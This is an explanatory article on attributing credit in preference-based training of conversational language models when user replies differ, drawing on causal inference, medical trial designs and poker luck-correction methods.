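# Attributing credit when compared conversations diverge because of different user replies

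## How whole conversations are compared, and why the user's replies matter

A conversational language model writes one side of a dialogue, reply by reply. To make a model better at long exchanges, such as tutoring, customer service or drafting a document with somebody, developers often take two complete conversations that began from the same request, have a person or another program pick the one that went better, and adjust the model toward what it did there. Evaluators can compare rival models in much the same way. But the user wrote the other side of each conversation, and users differ in ways that affect the result, since some explain patiently what they need and others give up after a single question. A conversation may win because the model made good choices or because the user happened to be forthcoming, and the verdict doesn't show which. Working out how much each decision in a long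 sequence contributed to the final result is a general problem that machine-learning researchers call credit assignment.

### A conversation as a sequence of decisions

The standard description comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a score and shifts toward the actions that scored well. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan et al., 2024) applies it to dialogue. The history, or state, sₜ is everything said before the model's t-th reply, and the action aₜ is that entire reply. The user then sends a message uₜ₊₁, which makes the next state sₜ₊₁ = (sₜ, aₜ, uₜ₊₁). The complete conversation, or trajectory τ, receives one final reward R(τ), which might be 1 if the user got what they came for and 0 if not, or a grade on a finer scale.

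Two rules generate every trajectory. The policy, π(a | s), is the model, which assigns a probability to each possible reply given the history. The transition rule, T(u | s, a), assigns a probability to each possible user message given the history and the model's latest reply. Training changes π but not T. When a model learns from single replies, T has no effect because the episode ends once the model stops writing. Gao and colleagues stress that in dialogue, by contrast, the next state is random even after the model's reply is fixed.

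In *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, T. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat the user's next message as depending on the history, the model's reply and a goal that the model cannot observe. They add that people with identical goals still word their requests differently and have different styles of interaction. The user's reply is therefore random both because the model does not know whom it is talking to and because the same person could have said something else.

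T also depends on the model's reply, so a conversation does not split into separate problems, one per turn. *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026) makes this point about a related task, choosing which of several language models should answer each turn. Each reply influences what the user writes next, so picking whatever scores best at the moment is short-sighted. The turns are independent only if the user's future messages don't depend on the dialogue so far, which seems unlikely in a real conversation.

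Given π and T, three averages describe how well things are going. The value V(s) = E[R | s] is the expected final reward from history s when the model carries on with its policy. The action value Q(s, a) = E[R | s, a] is the expected final reward when the model gives the particular reply a at that history and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

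and it measures how much better a reply is than the policy's average reply at the same point. Weighted by the policy's own probabilities, the advantages at any history sum to zero. Pan and Schökopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, use these definitions and read the advantage as the causal effect of an action on the total reward.

V and Q both average over everything the user might say later, so neither depends on what this user went on to say. A trainer would like to know A, but a finished conversation supplies only R, which is one draw from the distribution of outcomes that Q averages. Wang and colleagues expect that a decent estimate of V would take many conversations, because each has only one reward, at the end, and users vary a lot.

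### From verdicts to training

Often nobody can write down R. Saying which of two conversations was better is easier, and the usual bridge from such verdicts to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that is closely related to chess ratings. It assigns each conversation a hidden score and assumes that

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = exp(R(τ₁)) / [exp(R(τ₁)) + exp(R(τ₂))] = σ(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)),

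where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores make the verdict a coin toss, a lead of 1 makes it 73% likely to go to the leader, and a lead of 3 makes it 95% likely. Only the difference counts, so adding a constant to both scores changes nothing. In practice researchers run the formula backwards: they gather many verdicts and look for the scores that make those verdicts most probable.

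The probability in this formula describes how a judge's choice between two finished conversations can vary. It doesn't include the randomness in users' replies, because those replies are already part of τ₁ and τ₂ when the judge reads them. Even with a perfectly consistent judge, that randomness would remain.

Two families of training methods use comparisons to change the model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of them, direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate step of fitting scores. The update raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected text, measured against a frozen reference model, and is larger when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. Trajectory-level DPO applies this update to whole conversations, so the preferred text is every turn the model wrote in the preferred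 conversation.

Group-relative training compares the scores of several conversations at once. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the best-known version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for mathematics problems. GRPO samples a group of answers to one question, scores each, subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and applies the result to every token (a word or piece of a word) in that answer. The group average takes the place of V at the opening prompt. In dialogue, the group consists of complete conversations. In *MIMESIS* (2026), the model trains by talking to a user simulator, a program that plays the user and is not itself updated during training. The user's messages remain in the model's input history, but the update skips them so that the model doesn't learn to produce them.

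### Why raters judge the whole conversation

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) build a training algorithm called MTPO on a set-up in which the judge compares two finished conversations with the same opening context. Having a rater mark each reply as it comes would be simpler, but they warn that labels on intermediate turns could introduce harmful biases, because later moves can drastically change the quality of an earlier one. For example, answering a user's query directly is usually right, but if the query leaves out something important, asking for it may be better. A rater who sees only the clarifying question and the direct answer side by side can hardly tell which is better, because the question's value depends on how the user responds and what the model then does with the response. Lang and colleagues also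 describe a seller who opens with too high a price, which looks like a mistake by itself but may be sensible as part of a bargaining strategy.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) trains an assistant to ask about missing details before it writes a description for an image generator. It defines the value of a question as the expected quality of the best result after hearing the answer, minus the expected quality of the best result available now. The first expectation is taken over all the answers the user might give. A rater who judges the question alone therefore has to imagine those answers and guess how well the model would use each one.

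Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) provide some experimental support in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. They suspect that reply-by-reply labelling has taught models to guess at what users mean, because annotators may prefer a complete but presumptuous answer to a question that has not delivered anything yet. They acknowledge that this explanation is speculative, but they did test another way of labelling. They took short factual queries with several defensible answers and simulated one user per answer. Each simulated user replied to the model's clarifying question, and the model then answered. The question's rank depended on the share of users who got the answer they had in mind, with ties going to a direct answer. Training on these labels improved F1, which combines how many of the given answers were right with how many of the right answers were given,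 by 4 to 5% over training on conventional labels for three different base models. The queries were trivia-like and the users simulated, so the result is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in everyday chat.

To produce their labels, Zhang and colleagues tried each question on every simulated user, so a question's rank reflected an average across users, which is close to Q. A rater who compares two single conversations sees how each one turned out, but for only one user per conversation.

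### What a single verdict costs

One drawback of waiting until the end of a conversation to judge it is that a single verdict covers every turn. Suppose a customer service agent asks a useful question, then makes an error, then repairs it, and the task succeeds. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard group-relative training gives all three moves the same credit. If the task had failed, all three would have received the same blame, including the useful question. A verdict between two conversations carries at most one bit of information, and if each conversation has ten model turns, that bit is the only feedback on twenty decisions.

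Zhao and colleagues are concerned there with the model's own turns, but the same verdict also covers the user's turns. Skipping the user's turns in the update stops the model from learning to imitate users, but it doesn't remove the effect those messages had on R. Because the update touches only the model's turns, those turns get the credit or blame for the user's replies.

Comparisons of this kind were never quite like for like. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early and influential demonstration of learning from human comparisons, people judged short stretches of behaviour that generally began from different states. The paper concedes that this "complicates the interpretation of human comparisons", though its algorithm coped. Two conversations from one prompt look better matched, but only until the first user reply. If the users say different things, the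 model's second turns answer different histories, and so do all the turns after that. (Restarting both conversations from one shared history is a way around this.)

### A worked example

A small case with made-up numbers shows how much damage this can do. A user sends an ambiguous request. The model either asks a clarifying question or answers at once, each with probability one half. The user is patient or impatient with equal chance, whatever the model does, and the user's first reply reveals which. From its second turn on the model follows a fixed rule with no randomness of its own, so anything still uncertain after that first reply comes from later user messages. The conversation ends in success (R = 1) or failure (R = 0), with these probabilities of success:

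| Model's opening | Patient user | Impatient user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Answer at once | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

At the opening history, Q is 0.60 for asking and 0.50 for answering, V is 0.55, and the advantages are +0.05 and −0.05. Asking is better by 0.10 both on average and with each type of user, so the model should learn to ask. But the user's type shifts the chance of success by 0.70, seven times as much as the model's choice does.

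The judge compares one conversation in which the model asked with one in which it answered, each with its own independently drawn user. It prefers a success to a failure and declares no winner if both conversations ended the same way. Asking wins with probability 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, and answering wins with probability 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. The other half of the comparisons have no winner. Of the comparisons with a winner, 40% favour answering, the worse opening.

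The judge made no error in any of these misleading verdicts, because the preferred conversation did go better. About four fifths of them come from cases where the model asked an impatient user a question and answered a patient user. These cases contribute 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.85 ≈ 0.16 of the 0.20.

One conversation can beat another even when the model opens both the same way. If the model asked in both, this happens 48% of the time (2 × 0.60 × 0.40), and if it answered in both, 50% of the time. So a trainer who samples pairs at random gets a winner in about half of them, whether or not the openings differ. When the openings are the same, the users account for the entire result, but trajectory-level DPO would still push the model toward the turns of the luckier conversation.

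The example's gap of 0.70 between users exaggerates the user's influence to make the arithmetic easier to follow. M R and colleagues found a much smaller gap when they tested their trained assistant on two kinds of simulated user, patient ones who answered every question and impatient ones who could stop at any point. When allowed one question per missing detail, the assistant recovered 78.2% of the details with patient users and 69.1% with impatient ones, a gap of about 9 points. Real people still varied a good deal in how many questions they answered. In a study with 76 participants, who could stop whenever they liked, the median was three answered questions per round, and the middle half of rounds ranged from one to five.

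The same study also casts doubt on the assumption that the model doesn't affect a user's patience. Participants answered an average of 4.90 questions with the untrained assistant and only 2.81 with the trained one, although both assistants would have kept asking up to a limit of 15. M R and colleagues suggest that people may stop once they feel they have communicated enough. If so, how long a user keeps answering depends partly on the model. In the example, the model has no effect on patience, so any difference in patience between two conversations is due to chance.

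## Noise, confounding and mediation: three roles of a user reply

How to treat a user's reply depends on what caused it and what it causes. If a model's replies make users more patient, the model should get credit for that patience, and adjusting for it would undervalue the replies. But if the model tended to ask questions of users who were already patient, we would overvalue asking unless we adjusted for their patience.

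Statisticians distinguish these roles with causal diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. The diagram here has three points: the model's reply, a fact about the user (such as their patience or the next message they send) and the final reward. The model's reply and the fact about the user each have an arrow into the reward. If no arrow connects the two, the user's influence is noise. If an arrow runs from the fact about the user to the model's reply, that fact is a confounder, because it influences both which reply the model gives and how the conversation ends. If the arrow runs from the model's reply to the fact about the user, that fact is a mediator, and the reply affects the reward partly by changing what the user does.

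### Noise

Take two conversations that start from the same prompt s. The model replies a in one and a′ in the other, and chance supplies each user without regard to the reply. By the definition of the action value Q,

E[R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′),

so the average difference in reward is exactly what the trainer wants to know. In the earlier example, where a patient or impatient user got either a clarifying question or an immediate answer, it is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10.

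A single difference is a poor estimate of that average. The two rewards have variances of 0.24 and 0.25, so their difference has a variance of 0.49 and a standard deviation of 0.70, around a mean of 0.10. Reducing the standard error to 0.05, half the size of the effect, requires 196 pairs.

People often call such a comparison "confounded" by the users' replies, but that is the wrong word, because patience had no influence on which reply the model gave. The distinction matters in practice. Noise averages out as conversations accumulate, whereas confounding stays the same size however many conversations one collects. (All this concerns plain averages of reward differences. Whether it survives the curve σ, which turns differences into preference probabilities, is a separate matter.)

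### Confounding in logged conversations

Now suppose the conversations come from the logs of a service whose model could see each user's past record and mostly asked questions of users who had answered questions before. Of 1,000 conversations, the model asked a question in 500 and answered at once in the other 500. Patient users make up 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. The chances of success are the same as before.

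| Opening | User | Conversations | Success | Chance of this opening for this user | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Patient | 400 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 500 |
| Ask | Impatient | 100 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 5 | 500 |
| Answer | Patient | 100 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 5 | 500 |
| Answer | Impatient | 400 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 500 |

The observed success rate is 0.81 for asking and 0.29 for answering. This gap of 0.52 is more than five times the true effect of 0.10. The other 0.42 arises because the share of patient users differs by 0.60 between the groups, and patience raises the success rate by 0.70.

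Choosing the model's opening at random removes the confounding, because the user's patience can't influence which opening they get. This requires control over the model before the conversations take place, and a willingness to give some users the opening that looks worse for them.

With old logs, an analyst can stratify, comparing patient users with patient users and impatient users with impatient users. The success rates of the two openings differ by 0.10 in both groups. Alternatively, the analyst can use inverse-probability weighting, which weights each conversation by one divided by the chance that this kind of user would get the opening they got. Each of the 100 impatient users who got a question then counts as five, both openings have equal weighted numbers of patient and impatient users, and the success rates are 0.60 and 0.50.

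Both methods require a record of every common cause of the opening and the outcome, and each opening must occur with each kind of user. Weighting also requires the right probabilities. If the model asked only one impatient user in a hundred, each such conversation would have a weight of 100, and a few of them would determine the result.

Randomizing the start of a conversation doesn't randomize the rest of it. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) describes a hypothetical experiment that randomly assigns people to a civil or an uncivil chatbot and then asks for their views on democratic institutions. A therapist who gets the uncivil chatbot calms it down, while an internet troll trades insults with it. The experiment identifies the effect of being assigned to the uncivil chatbot, but not the effect of the incivility people then experience, because their character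 helps to produce that incivility and probably also affects their views.

In training pairs, too, the users are independent of the model's opening, but the model's second reply depends on the user's first message. If patient users tend to get different second replies than impatient users do, and also succeed more often, then comparing second replies across conversations is confounded, even though comparing openings is not.

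Comparing replies properly at a later turn requires holding the history fixed. Fresh and Shin list the conditions for this, including that the next message be as good as random given the history, and that each message being compared have some chance of occurring after that history. They doubt the first condition because a transcript may miss beliefs or moods that influence both the next message and the outcome. This worry seems overstated when a language model writes the replies. The user's hidden traits can affect the model's reply only through the text it receives, so they can't affect it in any way the log misses if the log contains all of that text. The worry does apply if the log omits part of the input, such as a stored customer profile, or if a human wrote the replies.

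The lack of comparable cases is a bigger obstacle. After a few turns, almost every history is unique, so there is rarely a second conversation to compare it with. Fresh and Shin suggest grouping histories by a summary, such as low, medium or high civility. This allows more comparisons, but anything the summary leaves out can confound them again.

### Mediation, and what one may adjust for

In a different example, success depends on whether the user supplies some missing details. Users do so with probability 0.8 if the model asks a question and 0.3 if it answers immediately. Whether the model asked or answered, the conversation succeeds with probability 0.7 if the user gave the details and 0.2 if they didn't. Asking instead of answering therefore raises the probability of success by 0.25, from 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35 to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60.

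If an evaluator matches conversations by the user's reply to compare like with like, asking for details appears to make no difference. Both openings succeed 70% of the time among users who gave details and 20% of the time among those who didn't. Asking helped only by getting more users to give details, and matching holds the reply fixed.

A general rule comes from splitting Q according to any fact w about the conversation. Since Q(s, a) = Σ_w P(w | s, a) E[R | s, a, w], the difference between two replies is

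Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = Σ_w P(w | s, a) {E[R | s, a, w] − E[R | s, a′, w]} + Σ_w {P(w | s, a) − P(w | s, a′)} E[R | s, a′, w].

Matching on w measures the first sum and discards the second, which is the part of the effect that works by changing w. In the example, the first sum is 0 and the second is 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25. The second sum is zero if w is equally likely after either of the model's replies. When the model picks its reply at random given the history, this holds for any w that the reply does not affect, so one may adjust for such a w.

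It doesn't matter when anyone found out about w. If a user mentions in their fifth message that they are a nurse, they were already a nurse before the model wrote anything, so an analyst who knows every user's occupation may adjust for it. The mention itself can't be treated the same way, because a question from the model may have prompted it. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) places the same kind of restriction on baselines that use information from later in an episode.

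In logs where nobody randomized the reply, the rule isn't enough by itself. An analyst also has to block backdoor paths, which connect the reply and the outcome through an arrow pointing into the reply (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021). The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) warns that adjusting for the wrong variable can create bias even if its value was fixed before the treatment (here, the reply). It recommends adjusting only for earlier variables that directly or indirectly cause the treatment, the outcome or both.

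Matching on the user's reply can also do worse than hide an effect. Suppose half the users are forthcoming and half are reserved, but nobody records which. After a question, all forthcoming users and 60% of reserved users give details. After an immediate answer, 60% of forthcoming users and no reserved users do. With details, forthcoming users succeed 80% of the time and reserved users 60%. Without details, the rates are 30% and 10%. The overall figures are the same as before. Users give details 80% of the time after a question and 30% after an immediate answer, and asking succeeds 60% of the time, compared with 35% for answering.

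However, asking now appears worse both among users who gave details (0.73 against 0.80) and among those who gave none (0.10 against 0.16). This is because matching on the reply compares different kinds of people. Anyone who volunteers details without being asked must be forthcoming, but reserved people, who succeed less often, also give details when asked.

A variable with two causes, such as whether the user gives details here, is called a collider, and holding it fixed creates an association between its causes. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, includes an artificial example in which this turns a true coefficient of 0.20 into an estimate of −0.19.

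### Selection

Choosing which conversations to keep can introduce the same bias before any analysis begins. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) also calls it selection bias. In dialogue, dropping conversations that users abandoned is an obvious way to cause it.

In the earlier example with patient and impatient users, each opening has 100 conversations and half the users are patient. Suppose half of the impatient users leave when the model asks them a question, and everyone else finishes the conversation. Asking produces 60 successes and answering produces 50, but only 75 of the conversations with a question are complete. Among finished conversations, the success rates are therefore 0.80 and 0.50, so the measured effect of asking is 0.30 instead of 0.10. If asking had produced only 45 successes, it would have been the worse opening but would still have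 looked better, with a success rate of 0.60 among finished conversations. An abandoned conversation is one of the results of the model's reply, and the simplest remedy is to keep it in the data and give it a score.

Missing scores can bias a comparison between models. If only satisfied users fill in a questionnaire, which conversations get scored depends partly on the model, because the model affects user satisfaction. An analyst cannot recover the missing scores afterwards, but can look for signs that response rates and ratings move together.

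### A study of crisis counselling

Most research on logged conversations between people reports correlations. Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, tried to estimate causal effects using data from Crisis Text Line, a service whose volunteer counsellors exchange text messages with people in distress. They studied the first 80 conversations of each of 4,861 counsellors to find out whether the service would get better results by giving more conversations to counsellors with a certain habit, such as writing long messages or using positive language.

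The study measured success in two ways. The first was whether the texter rated the conversation as helpful. Only 29% of conversations were rated, and 87% of raters found theirs helpful. The second was whether the conversation came to a proper close, as 72% did, or ended because the texter stopped responding. This measure covers every conversation, so it isn't skewed by who chose to answer the questionnaire, but it is cruder, because a texter may stop responding for an unrelated reason, such as a dead phone battery. As a check on the ratings, the study compared how often each counsellor was rated with how good the ratings were, and found almost no correlation (0.02). That is reassuring about comparisons between counsellors, but it doesn't show that the texters who gave ratings were typical of all texters.

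Confounding arises from how texters are assigned to counsellors. Suicidal thoughts came up in 28% of conversations in the morning and 22% in the afternoon. Conversations closed properly 75% of the time between midnight and 6 a.m., compared with 68% between noon and 6 p.m. A counsellor who works nights therefore meets different people from one who works days. Counsellors choose their shifts, but the service assigns texters more or less at random within each shift, so Zhang and colleagues compared counsellors only within the same shift.

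Another bias arises because counsellors react to texters. A counsellor who often writes "you're welcome" may just have had grateful texters. Measuring habits and results in the same conversations mixes up the counsellor's effect on texters with the texters' effect on the counsellor. The study therefore measured each counsellor's habits in their even-numbered conversations and their results in the odd-numbered ones. A texter in one conversation can't have shaped what the counsellor did in another, provided the conversations are separate.

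These corrections changed the findings considerably. Conversations in which the texter disappears are short by definition, so the difference in average length between conversations that closed properly (28.4 messages) and the others (20.0) is not good evidence that counsellors should keep people talking. The link between a counsellor's typical conversation length and their closure rate shrank drastically when the two were measured on different conversations, and it was no longer significant after the comparison within shifts. The apparent benefit of positive language also came largely from circumstances, perhaps because some texters were easier to help. Longer messages and wording closer to the texter's own still looked promising for ratings.

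The remaining effect was modest. Given two counsellors in the same shift, a model based on their past habits picked the one with better future ratings 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For closure, it was right 50.8% of the time. In a simulation that assigned all of a shift's conversations to the top quarter of counsellors, ratings improved in 74% of shifts, but closure didn't improve significantly.

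Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that assignment wasn't perfectly random, since the service gives priority to clear cases of suicidal thoughts, and that experienced counsellors may handle several conversations at once. A more important limitation for training a language model is that the study estimates the effect of choosing one counsellor over another, while a trainer who updates a model on its individual replies needs to know the effect of changing what is written. For example, if long messages are a sign of eloquence, telling every counsellor to write more could achieve nothing.

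### Sequential decisions in medicine

A user message in the middle of a conversation usually has two roles. It mediates the effect of the model's previous reply, which helped to cause it, and it confounds the effect of the next reply, which responds to it. Medical statisticians have dealt with this combination for decades. The *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* describes the standard example, the HIV drug zidovudine. A patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, helps to predict both whether they will get the drug and how long they will live, but earlier doses of the drug also affect the count.

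Ignoring the count leaves the later doses confounded. Holding it fixed goes wrong as well, for reasons that *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* sets out: it blocks part of the effect of earlier doses, and it can introduce collider bias. The statistician James Robins developed methods that avoid both errors by averaging over the intermediate variable as it would actually turn out. *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* gives the formula for two treatments. For two model replies a₁ and a₂ after a prompt s, with a user message u in between, it becomes

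E[R under a₁ then a₂] = Σ_u P(u | s, a₁) E[R | s, a₁, u, a₂].

The second factor includes the user's message, which removes the message's confounding of a₂. In the first factor, which is the transition rule T, the message's probability can depend on a₁, so the effect of a₁ through the message is kept.

An equivalent method weights each conversation by one over the product of the probabilities of the model's replies in it. Both methods require a record of all common causes at every turn, and the weights quickly become very large. If the model chooses between two kinds of reply with equal probability at each of ten turns, one conversation in 1,024 follows any particular sequence.

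Trials can build in the randomness that logs may lack. *Time-varying SMART design and data analysis methods for evaluating adaptive intervention effects* describes the sequential multiple assignment randomized trial, or SMART, which Susan Murphy pioneered, building on work by Lavori and Dawson. Researchers randomize people between first treatments, observe how they respond, and then randomize some or all of them again, between options that can depend on the response. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing among such designs, works through a hypothetical trial of 400 people in which half don't respond early on. Randomizing only the non-responders again, at week 2, leaves 50 people in each of their four groups, which suggests that groups would quickly become too small over a ten-turn conversation.

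Micro-randomized trials can handle many more decisions because they estimate the effect of one decision at a time. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the design with HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages walking. Five times a day for 42 days, the app sent each of 37 people an activity suggestion with probability 0.6, unless they were driving or otherwise unable to act on it. Suggestions raised the number of steps in the next half hour by about 14%, although the confidence interval just included zero. The estimated effect fell from 66% on the first day to 16% midway through the study.

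Even in these trials, a careless analysis can bring bias back. *Linear mixed models with endogenous covariates* (2019) reports the somewhat surprising result that a common type of regression model can give a biased estimate of a randomized treatment's effect when it includes variables that earlier treatments influenced.

Similar trials now exist for AI tools. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) describes one in a psychotherapy class, where the system chose among four kinds of review activity with equal probability after each practice session. The trial randomized what happened between conversations, but the same design could apply to turns within them. Randomizing turns is in one respect easy with a language model, because it normally draws its replies at random already, with probabilities that the developer can compute. A developer who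 used simulated users would still have to check that each one stays the same person whichever reply it receives. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Intervention* that simulated users may not.

Step counts are available half an hour after each suggestion, whereas a conversation may have only one reward at the end. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, extends the analysis to that situation. The quantity of interest is the change in the final outcome if a person gets treatment 1 rather than treatment 0 at decision t, while everything before and after follows the trial's usual random rule. When both options are always available, it equals

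E[1{aₜ = 1} R / π(1 | sₜ) − 1{aₜ = 0} R / π(0 | sₜ)],

where 1{·} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is the average of Q(sₜ, 1) − Q(sₜ, 0) over the histories that occur at that point. It uses only the probability of the reply at turn t, so the weights don't multiply across turns, and it includes whatever the reply achieves through later user messages. The price is that R still contains all the noise from the rest of the conversation.

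Qian applied the method to HeartSteps and found that early suggestions improved people's habits at the end of the study more than later ones did. The effect of any one suggestion also depends on how often people receive the others, since they can tire of them. A clarifying question presumably loses value in the same way if the model then asks five more.

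## Separating skill from luck in a single conversation

Randomized trials estimate the effect of a reply averaged over many conversations. A trainer looking at one finished conversation wants to know how much of its result came from what the model said and how much from what this user said. Pan and Schölkopf show that the final reward splits exactly into these parts if the value functions V and Q are known.

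The method is to follow the expected reward through the conversation. Before the model writes anything, it is V(s₁). The model's first reply moves it to Q(s₁, a₁), the user's message moves it to V(s₂), the next reply moves it to Q(s₂, a₂), and so on until the conversation ends and the expected reward becomes the actual reward R. Adding up all the moves gives

R = V(s₁) + Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) + Σₜ L(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

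where A is the advantage, Q − V, and L(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) = V(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the luck term. (After the last turn, V(sₜ₊₁) is simply R.) The equation holds because every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

Pan and Schölkopf derive the luck term by imagining a second player, "nature", who chooses whatever the model doesn't. In dialogue, nature picks the user's next message, given the history and the model's reply, with the probabilities in the transition rule T. The luck term is nature's advantage, or how much better this message was for the final reward than nature's average message at that point. If users always responded to the same reply in the same way, every luck term would be zero, and the reward would equal V(s₁) plus the model's advantages.

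In the earlier example with patient and impatient users, the model asks a question or answers at once with equal probability, and V at the start is 0.55. Here are two of the conversations that can result:

| | Answer at once, patient user, success | Ask, impatient user, failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Model's opening (skill) | −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
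| User's first reply (luck) | +0.35 | −0.35 | +0.70 |
| Rest of the conversation (luck) | +0.15 | −0.25 | +0.40 |
| Final reward | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The first conversation scores 1.00 higher than the second, with −0.10 from skill and +1.10 from luck. A trainer who knew these figures would push the model toward asking, even though the conversation in which it asked failed.

The patient user was patient before the conversation began, but the +0.35 appears only with their first message because V depends on the text so far. Until that message arrives, V averages over both types of user. "Luck" here therefore includes finding out which type of user this is, as well as what that person then decides to say.

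### What averages out and what doesn't

Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the average of V(sₜ₊₁) over all the messages the user might send, so the luck term averages to zero given the history and the model's reply, even when the reply changes how users behave. In the earlier example about missing details, the chance of success is 0.70 once the user has supplied them, while Q is 0.60 for asking for them and 0.35 for answering immediately. A user who supplies the details therefore contributes +0.10 of luck after a question but +0.35 after an immediate answer. The luck is smaller after a question because the model has already received credit for making the helpful message more likely.

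Each term has an average of zero whatever came before it, so the terms are also uncorrelated and their variances add up. In the example with patient and impatient users, the reward has a variance of 0.2475. The model's choice of opening accounts for 0.0025 of this, or 1%. The user's first reply and the rest of the conversation account for 0.1225 each, so luck produces the other 99%.

None of this holds once someone has selected the conversations that succeeded. In this example, luck averages about +0.45 among the successful conversations, because a good result is evidence of good luck. A trainer who keeps only the preferred conversations is therefore keeping mostly lucky ones.

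### Luck correction in poker

People who evaluate poker programs worked out the same decomposition much earlier, because a weak player with good cards can beat a strong one for thousands of hands. *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* (Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues, 2006) showed how to subtract the luck of the cards from a player's winnings. Its main result is that the corrected winnings have the right average even if the value function is a bad guess. This works because, for any function, the value after the card that was dealt minus the average value over every card that could have been dealt is zero on average. A poor guess only removes less noise. The evaluator does have to know the probabilities of the cards.

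*Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation* (White and Bowling, 2009) expresses a player's winnings as the sum of position, skill and luck, which correspond to V(s₁), the advantages and the luck terms. Zinkevich's group had used a poker expert's betting rules to build the value function. White and Bowling instead fitted one to past hands, choosing the function that minimized the variance of the corrected winnings.

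*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) also corrects for the player's own random choices. Good poker players bluff at random, so they can also be lucky in which moves they pick. An evaluator who knows the probabilities of those moves can average out this luck, as with the cards. The method also averages over the private cards that the player could have held.

| Game | What the correction covers | Standard deviation before | After | Reduction |
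|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player limit, program against itself (Zinkevich and colleagues) | Cards, expert value function | 4.9 | 2.1 | 57% |
| Two-player limit, program against humans (White and Bowling) | Cards, learned value function | 5.67 | 2.39 | 58% |
| Two-player no-limit, programs (White and Bowling) | Cards, learned value function | 42.3 | 32.4 | 23% |
| Six-player limit, programs (White and Bowling) | Cards, learned value function | 28.0 | 22.9 | 18% |
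| Two-player no-limit, program against itself (Burch and colleagues) | Cards and one player's own choices | 25.96 | 8.10 | 69% |

The units differ between studies, so only the last column is comparable. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so reducing the standard deviation by 69% means about a tenth as many hands are needed. In a match between an expert and a program, Zinkevich and colleagues needed about 100 corrected hands to rule out a tie at the 95% level, compared with 800 uncorrected hands.

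The correction can even reverse a result. Pluribus, a program that played six-player poker against professionals, lost an average of 70 thousandths of a big blind (the standard forced bet) per hand, with a standard error of 88. After correction, it had won an average of 48, with a standard error of 25. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) uses the same 10,000 hands to show how the correction can go wrong. By tuning the value function on the hands they were evaluating, Kim and Sandholm could "prove", with overwhelming statistical significance, that each of the 14 players had won and also that each had lost. The correction is guaranteed to be unbiased only if the evaluator fixes the value function before looking at the data. A function learned without such tuning can still be useless if it is learned from too little data.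 One of theirs gave a standard error of 99, which is worse than no correction.

Evaluators of dialogue can only partly do the same. A developer can compute the probabilities of a language model's replies, and so can correct for the model's random choices. This makes sense for someone who only wants to know how well the model does on average, since those choices are then noise too, but they are exactly what matters to someone deciding which replies to reinforce. The user is harder to correct for, being more like the opponent in poker than the deck. Nobody knows the probabilities of a real person's replies, and the poker methods don't correct for the choices of a player whose strategy is unknown.

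Getting those probabilities wrong causes bias that more data won't remove. Suppose an evaluator believes that 80% of users who get a question are patient, when only 50% are. The evaluator then expects questions to succeed 81% of the time, and so counts a patient user as +0.14 of luck and an impatient one as −0.56. Across the actual users, this averages to −0.21 instead of zero. Subtracting this apparent bad luck raises the success rate for asking from 0.60 to 0.81. If the evaluator made the same mistake about users who got an immediate answer, both rates would rise by 0.21 and the difference between the two openings would still be correct. Otherwise, asking would look far better than it is.

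A user simulator avoids this problem, at least for simulated users. After each model reply, the developer can have the simulator generate several alternative user messages and average the value function over them. The correction then averages zero again, even if the value function is poor.

### Learning the luck terms from data

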